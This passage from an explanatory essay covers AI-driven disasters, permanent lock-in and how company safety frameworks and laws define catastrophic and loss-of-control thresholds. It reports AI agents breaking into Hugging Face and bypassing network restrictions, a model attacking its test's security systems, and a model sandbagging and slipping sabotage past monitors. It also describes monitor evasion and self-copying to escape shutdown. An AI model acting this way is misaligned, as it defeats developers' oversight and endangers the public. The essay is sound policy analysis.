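A disaster could also start a war if one country blamed another for it. It may be hard to tell whether a cyberattack came from a foreign government, a criminal or an AI that nobody was directing. OpenAI took days to notice its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and that delay could have been dangerous if the target had been a rival country's power grid.

Martin regards war as the biggest threat among his scenarios, because new technology has often done its worst damage in wars. He mentions AI-designed weapons, automated command systems that misjudge an attack, and leaders who believe that whoever wins the race to build advanced AI will win everything. A disaster might make all of these worse by giving each government a reason to arm quickly and distrust the others.

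War can have permanent effects either by killing too many people for society to recover, which Rodriguez's work suggests is difficult, or by deciding who rules afterwards. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union controlled much of eastern Europe for more than 40 years, but that control ended. The winner of a future war might stay in power longer if it also controlled the most advanced AI.

### A hurried handover

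Desperate people take risks they would otherwise refuse. Sotala lists desperation among the reasons people might deliberately set a powerful AI free, alongside profit, crime, ethical conviction and misplaced confidence in its safety. He has in mind someone who would otherwise soon die, but governments can be desperate too. During a severe pandemic, a health ministry that had lost many of its staff might let an AI system allocate hospital beds, run supply chains and direct vaccine research because nothing else worked quickly enough.

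The decision might save a great many lives, and nobody would need to trick the ministry into making it, but it would cause trouble later. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation can keep the legal right to switch a system off, and physical access to it, yet become unable to work without it. By then, the people who used to do the work have retired or died, and the old procedures are gone. They suggest keeping independent backups and trained people, and rehearsing the switch back, all of which are hard to do in the middle of an emergency.

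There is some evidence that habits formed in an emergency partly persist. In the United States, remote medical appointments surged in the spring of 2020 and later fell, but not to their earlier level. Handing a government's decisions to AI would be a much bigger change, and patients and doctors could return to in-person appointments when they preferred them. A handover would become permanent only if people could no longer go back, which might happen because the AI resisted or because it controlled so much that they could not survive without it while replacing it.

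A disaster would also increase the competitive pressure to delegate to AI. If one country recovered faster because it relied more on AI, its rivals would have less time to be cautious before copying it.

### What could stop a regime from ending

Every emergency regime of the past ended, whether because of a leader's death, a revolt, a lost war or a new generation with different values. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove each of these causes. He builds on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who say that a feature of society is locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards.

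Under this definition, rulers have locked in their values if they almost certainly won't change their minds, even if they could. This makes lock-in easier to achieve than if it required a society that nobody could change.

MacAskill describes how a government that dominates the world could make its constitution last forever. It would train an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then give the AGI control of the police and army, or build every military robot to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in a dispute. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident could destroy it. Because an AI's goals might drift as it learns, the government would periodically reload the original AGI to check its successors. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US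 Constitution.

Lock-in does not strictly require one world power, because two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty if each could verify that the other's military AIs followed it.

The other mechanisms remove the usual sources of change. A ruler who could live indefinitely, or train an AI to imitate him closely, would not leave a succession crisis. People might choose the values of the AIs they create, and eventually of their children, so that the next generation never rebelled. They might alter their own minds so they could no longer doubt their religion or party. MacAskill thinks a future dictatorship might not need much surveillance, because its citizens would sincerely support it.

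He doesn't claim to be confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, mostly through things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is his own judgement, and he assumes that AGI is reasonably likely to arrive in our lifetimes and to speed up technological progress enormously.

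MacAskill's view seems to conflict with history, since empires, religions and constitutions have always changed. He replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles, but this shows only that constant change can end. His recipe also requires rulers to give an AGI exactly the goals they intend, which developers can't yet do reliably. If they got it wrong, a misaligned AI would control the army, and humans might still lose control permanently.

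None of these steps requires a disaster. A government could take them all after a quiet election, or a company could take them without any government. A disaster matters if it changes who holds power when the technology arrives. If a regime that takes power in an emergency has a 5% chance of ending each year, it has a 77% chance of still being in power when the tools for lock-in arrive 5 years after the disaster, but only an 8% chance if they arrive 50 years after it. The same disaster would therefore be much more dangerous shortly before AGI than long before it.

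A disaster could also lock in a future that is somewhat worse but not terrible. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that concentrating on "drastic" losses misses this. If an AI kept humans alive the way people keep giant pandas, in a future otherwise worth almost nothing, that would clearly count as an existential catastrophe. Permanently weaker courts might not, in which case Sienicki and Sienicki's formula would leave them out.

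### Whether people learn from disasters

Disasters can also make the future safer. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both superpowers, and within a year they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Bales accepts that dramatic AI accidents might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, though he mentions this only in a footnote. If this were the usual result, the top row of the table would be about right.

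A very large death toll doesn't guarantee a quick response. The World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after Covid-19 appeared. It left for later negotiation one of the most disputed parts, which covers sharing samples of dangerous germs and the benefits of research on them.

The AI break-ins of 2026 are a small test of how people respond to warnings about AI. No one died and the damage was slight, but the companies involved reacted within weeks. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and paused one kind of training for two weeks. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

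Despite these measures, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past network restrictions on 20 September and sent a query to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI then announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also dropped plans for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits its testers set. Giving up a release is expensive, so this is better evidence of learning than a statement of concern would be. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and its competitors don't have to stop.

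The US government has been much more reluctant. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. Earlier that month, Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, so not every company resisted binding rules.

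Days before the accord, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, similar to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Such a channel could reduce the risk that one country mistakes an accident for an attack.

All of this happened within three months of a break-in that hurt nobody, so it is too early to say that the warnings failed. But the response so far suggests that companies act faster than legislators, and that incidents without victims are not enough to produce binding rules in the United States. A disaster with 10 million deaths would create far more pressure, but some of the likely measures, such as close monitoring of anyone with powerful computers, are the ones Martin fears would become permanent. Whether society learns from the disaster or ends up with lasting emergency powers depends on whether those powers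 come with an end date that courts and voters can still enforce.

### How far this lowers the floor

In June 1914, a 19-year-old with a pistol killed an Austrian archduke and set off a war in which millions died. The death toll was that high almost entirely because of Europe's alliances, armies and railway timetables, not because of the pistol. If a capability floor meant the least ability that could start a chain of events ending in a given outcome, the floor for every outcome would be close to zero, and the idea would be useless.

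The objection is more useful if the floor includes a minimum probability. Suppose an outcome counts as feasible only if an AI that tried to cause a disaster would have at least a 1% chance of bringing the outcome about. If an AI has a 10% chance of killing 10 million people, and a disaster of that size has a 5% chance of leading to permanent loss, the combined chance of permanent loss is only 0.5%. If the second probability is 30% instead, the combined chance is 3%, and the floor for the worst outcome falls to the level needed for mass killing. The answer therefore depends on how likely a disaster is to lead to permanent loss, which nobody has measured. The evidence on recovery supports the lower figure, 5%, for most disasters of that size.

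Releasing a disease would be a poor way for a misaligned AI to try to rule the world. The plan would rely on frightened people making a series of mistakes, and a human government with every reason to destroy the AI would be most likely to benefit. A badly designed AI might still set off the same events by accident.

Most routes from a survivable disaster to a permanently bad future still require highly capable AI at the end. Turbulence leads to permanent loss of control when a later AI system takes over, and emergency rule becomes permanent when machines can replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate. The first AI can therefore be less capable, but making the loss permanent takes roughly as much capability as before. The exceptions are disasters so large that the survivors can't rebuild, which would take far more than 10 million deaths.

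This is less reassuring if very capable AI is already in wide use when the disaster happens. People's reactions don't depend closely on the number of dead, as the long emergency after 11 September shows. If a government already had the means to enforce its rule permanently, a disaster much smaller than a global catastrophe might persuade it to use them.

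## How safety frameworks and laws draw the line

To help prevent AI disasters, developers publish safety frameworks that set out in advance which levels of ability call for which safeguards. California, New York and the European Union have written their own rules. Most of these frameworks and rules combine a size of harm, such as a number of deaths, with a list of AI abilities or behaviours that could cause it.

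### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Harm can meet this definition and still fall well short of a global catastrophe.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI ability most closely: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical level. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

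In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with last year's models instead, each might add only a little and none would ever reach the threshold.

OpenAI rates a model Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a dangerous agent from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human involvement. The second condition covers a misaligned AI acting alone, which trials with novices don't test. OpenAI thinks a threat at this level could cause millions of deaths, so this threshold comes closer than its others to describing a global catastrophe.

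### The first Critical model

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, placed GPT-6 Astra at this level, the first model to reach it.

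Part of the evidence came from experts who tested Astra on a hardened web browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both, and combined the browser flaws into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. It also scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of the material, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

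This is better evidence about defended systems than AISI's undefended ranges could provide. But it concerns a browser rather than a power grid, and the Critical level doesn't require a model to keep a service down while crews repair it.

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training over the summer. It then judged the new safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. The Critical designation therefore restricted the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI also set the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it and decided that the safeguards were enough.

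OpenAI based part of its case for releasing Astra on how the model tends to behave. It took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is a reason to expect better behaviour from Astra, but it doesn't reduce what someone who got past its safeguards could do with it.

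According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors. The Critical label covers only hacking, so it doesn't reflect these oversight problems.

### Twice the pace of progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for weapons, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic has listed its capability thresholds among its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, complains that the new version drops the company's commitment to slow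 down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable.

Anthropic would reach another threshold, on AI research, if AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The company later accepted that this wording was ambiguous, because it could mean that overall AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April it chose the first meaning, in a note quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects extracts from AI documents.

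The difference matters because research also needs computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' output multiplied by the square root of computing power. Doubling output alone would then make progress only about 41% faster. Researchers would have to become four times as productive to double the pace.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as relying on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models have done. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can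 be true, as Zinner notes, because no test of a single model can settle how fast a company's research is moving.

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is harder to reach than Anthropic's line. OpenAI would have to either build an AI research scientist better than any human, or make an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. The two companies use different baselines, but a developer improving its models at three times its old pace would probably be over Anthropic's line and, unless it had such a scientist, under OpenAI's.

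### Getting past the overseers

Stix and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and other companies have committed to assess abilities that could help an AI "undermine human control". In DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model reaches the lower of two levels when it understands its situation and can act stealthily enough that, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. It reaches the higher level when the company can't rule this out even while monitoring what the model writes, including its reasoning.

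These levels are more closely related to loss of control than tests of virology or hacking are. But they measure whether an AI could get past its overseers, and an AI that did so might still need people to run its power stations. A "significant" loss of control could also last only a week.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, has a similar but more detailed scale. At Tier 2 for loss of control, a model is roughly as good as a human expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of detection. At Tier 3, it is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can hide so well that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control. For example, it can acquire resources while people actively try to stop it. OpenAI calls its tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

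### What the laws count

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets a much lower threshold for harm. It applies to the risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, evade its developer's or user's control, or act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

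An incident can therefore be catastrophic under Californian law and still fall below the $1.4 billion threshold that Apollo Research used to mark off a mere Deviation. OpenAI uses both California's figures and its own much higher ones, and says its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently from the law.

SB 53 also requires developers to report any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but it doesn't define loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so this requirement would not have covered it.

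New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's law. Both states' rules may be short-lived, because a draft federal bill from Anthropic would override much state law on AI, according to Mowshowitz.

The European Union's code of practice names four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It gives no number of deaths or dollars, and developers who sign it set their own capability thresholds for each risk. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is binding. The Act comes closest to mentioning permanence in its list of serious incidents, which includes a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, such as power and water. That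 wording doesn't cover a permanent loss of human control.

| Text | Outcome covered | Size of harm | Ability measured | Is permanence mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological, chemical and cyber attacks; AI progress too fast to oversee | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Help with weapons, hacking, automated AI research | Only as one possible reason to track a danger |
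| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | For loss of control: autonomy, deception, evading monitors | No |
| Anthropic, CB-1, CB-2 and AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; faster AI progress | No number | Help with weapons; doubling the pace of progress | No |
| Google DeepMind, misalignment levels | AI undermining human control | No number | Awareness of its situation, stealth | No |
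| California, SB 53 | Weapons, unsupervised attacks and crimes, evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None set by the law | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Close to California after amendment | None set by the law | No |
| EU code of practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | No number | Developers choose their own levels | Not required for loss of control |

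### When control counts as lost

The EU code counts any failure to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model as loss of control. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 used the term only where there was no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 edition relaxed this slightly to include cases in which people could regain control at enormous cost.

Suppose an AI agent copies itself to a rented server and its developer needs three days to find it and switch it off. Under the European wording, the developer has lost control of the model for those three days. The 2025 report's definition doesn't count this as a loss of control as long as the developer has a clear way to find the copy. If the developer never finds it, the case probably meets both definitions, though the copy may do very little harm.

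The difference makes sense because the texts serve different purposes. A regulator wants developers to act while a failure is still small, so a broad definition is useful. The Safety Report assesses whether an extreme scenario is possible, and a broad definition would mix that scenario up with ordinary software faults. People can draw wrong conclusions when they use one text's definition for the other's purpose. For example, someone could cite an incident that meets the European definition as evidence that a permanent loss of control has begun, or cite the absence of a permanent loss as evidence that developers have nothing to report.

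A definition can also be too broad even for a regulator. A 2025 bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control to include an AI behaving contrary to its instructions or operating beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that includes a customer-service chatbot that gives cooking advice. Stix and colleagues warn that without a clear, common definition, people may raise false alarms over events that fall short of loss of control, which could make the threat seem remote and speculative.

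### Stand-ins for permanent disempowerment

None of these thresholds measures whether an AI could permanently disempower humanity. The loss-of-control levels cover part of what an AI would need to overcome resistance, but they leave out any robots, chip factories or power stations it could run by itself.

OpenAI's rules for choosing which dangers to track help explain why. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Permanent disempowerment would be impossible to remedy, but it can still fail to qualify. Nobody has a way to measure the ability to cause it, and a painless transfer of power to AI might cause no deaths or economic damage, in which case it would not count as severe.

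OpenAI studies whether an AI could survive outside human control by copying itself, resisting shutdown and paying for its own computers, but it does not set High and Critical levels for this ability. The company calls the ability autonomous replication and adaptation, and made it a "research category" in 2025 because it thought the threat models were not yet mature enough.

Companies instead use automated AI research as a stand-in for loss of control. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI reasons that AI improving itself could advance faster than people can understand or supervise, and people could then lose practical control over how it develops. This is similar to the worry that an AI with modest capabilities could corrupt its successor. A developer that notices the acceleration early has time to strengthen its oversight before a much more capable system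 exists.

But an AI research threshold can mislead in both directions as a stand-in for loss of control. If research sped up greatly at a company that monitors its models well, while AI still depended on millions of workers, humans would not be close to losing control. Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace people across the economy, which could arrive at the ordinary pace of progress without any model crossing an AI research threshold.

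OpenAI's Tier 3 comes closest to describing an AI that could take over, since it requires a model to be better than the best humans at most complex projects. But a large number of human-level AIs working together might be able to take over before any model reaches Tier 3, and Tier 2 describes AIs of roughly that kind.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a new kind of line in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wants to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if developers have aligned it perfectly. It suggests setting these limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and letting developers pass the first threshold only if they can still monitor their models. It doesn't say where that threshold should be.

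This is the clearest attempt by a developer to set a limit specifically to protect human control. The requirement to monitor models is the stronger part, given what OpenAI found with Astra. Perplexity gives some indication of a model's general ability, but it doesn't show whether the model can run a mine, command an army or replace a civil service.

### Acting at the lower floors

Even someone who cares mainly about the permanent outcomes has good reason to support thresholds on weapons and hacking. An AI that could seize control by force would probably be able to hack well long before it could hold power, so a cyber threshold is likely to give earlier warning. OpenAI's defences for Astra include isolated computers and monitors that can stop unauthorised actions, both of which would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to escape. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and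 enough autonomy might get around the company's monitoring and so compromise its ability to track every other risk.

Lower thresholds are also easier to enforce. A court can count 50 deaths, but it can't establish that humanity will never regain its influence. If a law applied only after a permanent loss of influence, nobody would have the power to enforce it.

The argument that these thresholds give early warning is weaker if people lose control without an attack. Safeguards such as refusing to write malware and screening users for terrorists would not slow a society that was handing its economy and government to obedient AI. Each model might pass every test of weapons, hacking and stealth while people's ability to change course kept shrinking. A government that relied on these thresholds could reasonably but mistakenly believe it was watching for the worst outcome.

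The companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic has changed its wording for novel weapons, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework* to suit future models. Revisions can be improvements, since nobody knew in 2025 what a model like Astra would be able to do. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision makes a threshold better or just more convenient for the company.

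Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei has proposed a law that would require risk assessments before training, limit recursive self-improvement, and let regulators block the training or release of models they considered too dangerous. To cover gradual disempowerment as well, a regulator would need to track how much work AI does across the economy and whether people could still take it back. No developer can find this out by testing its own model.
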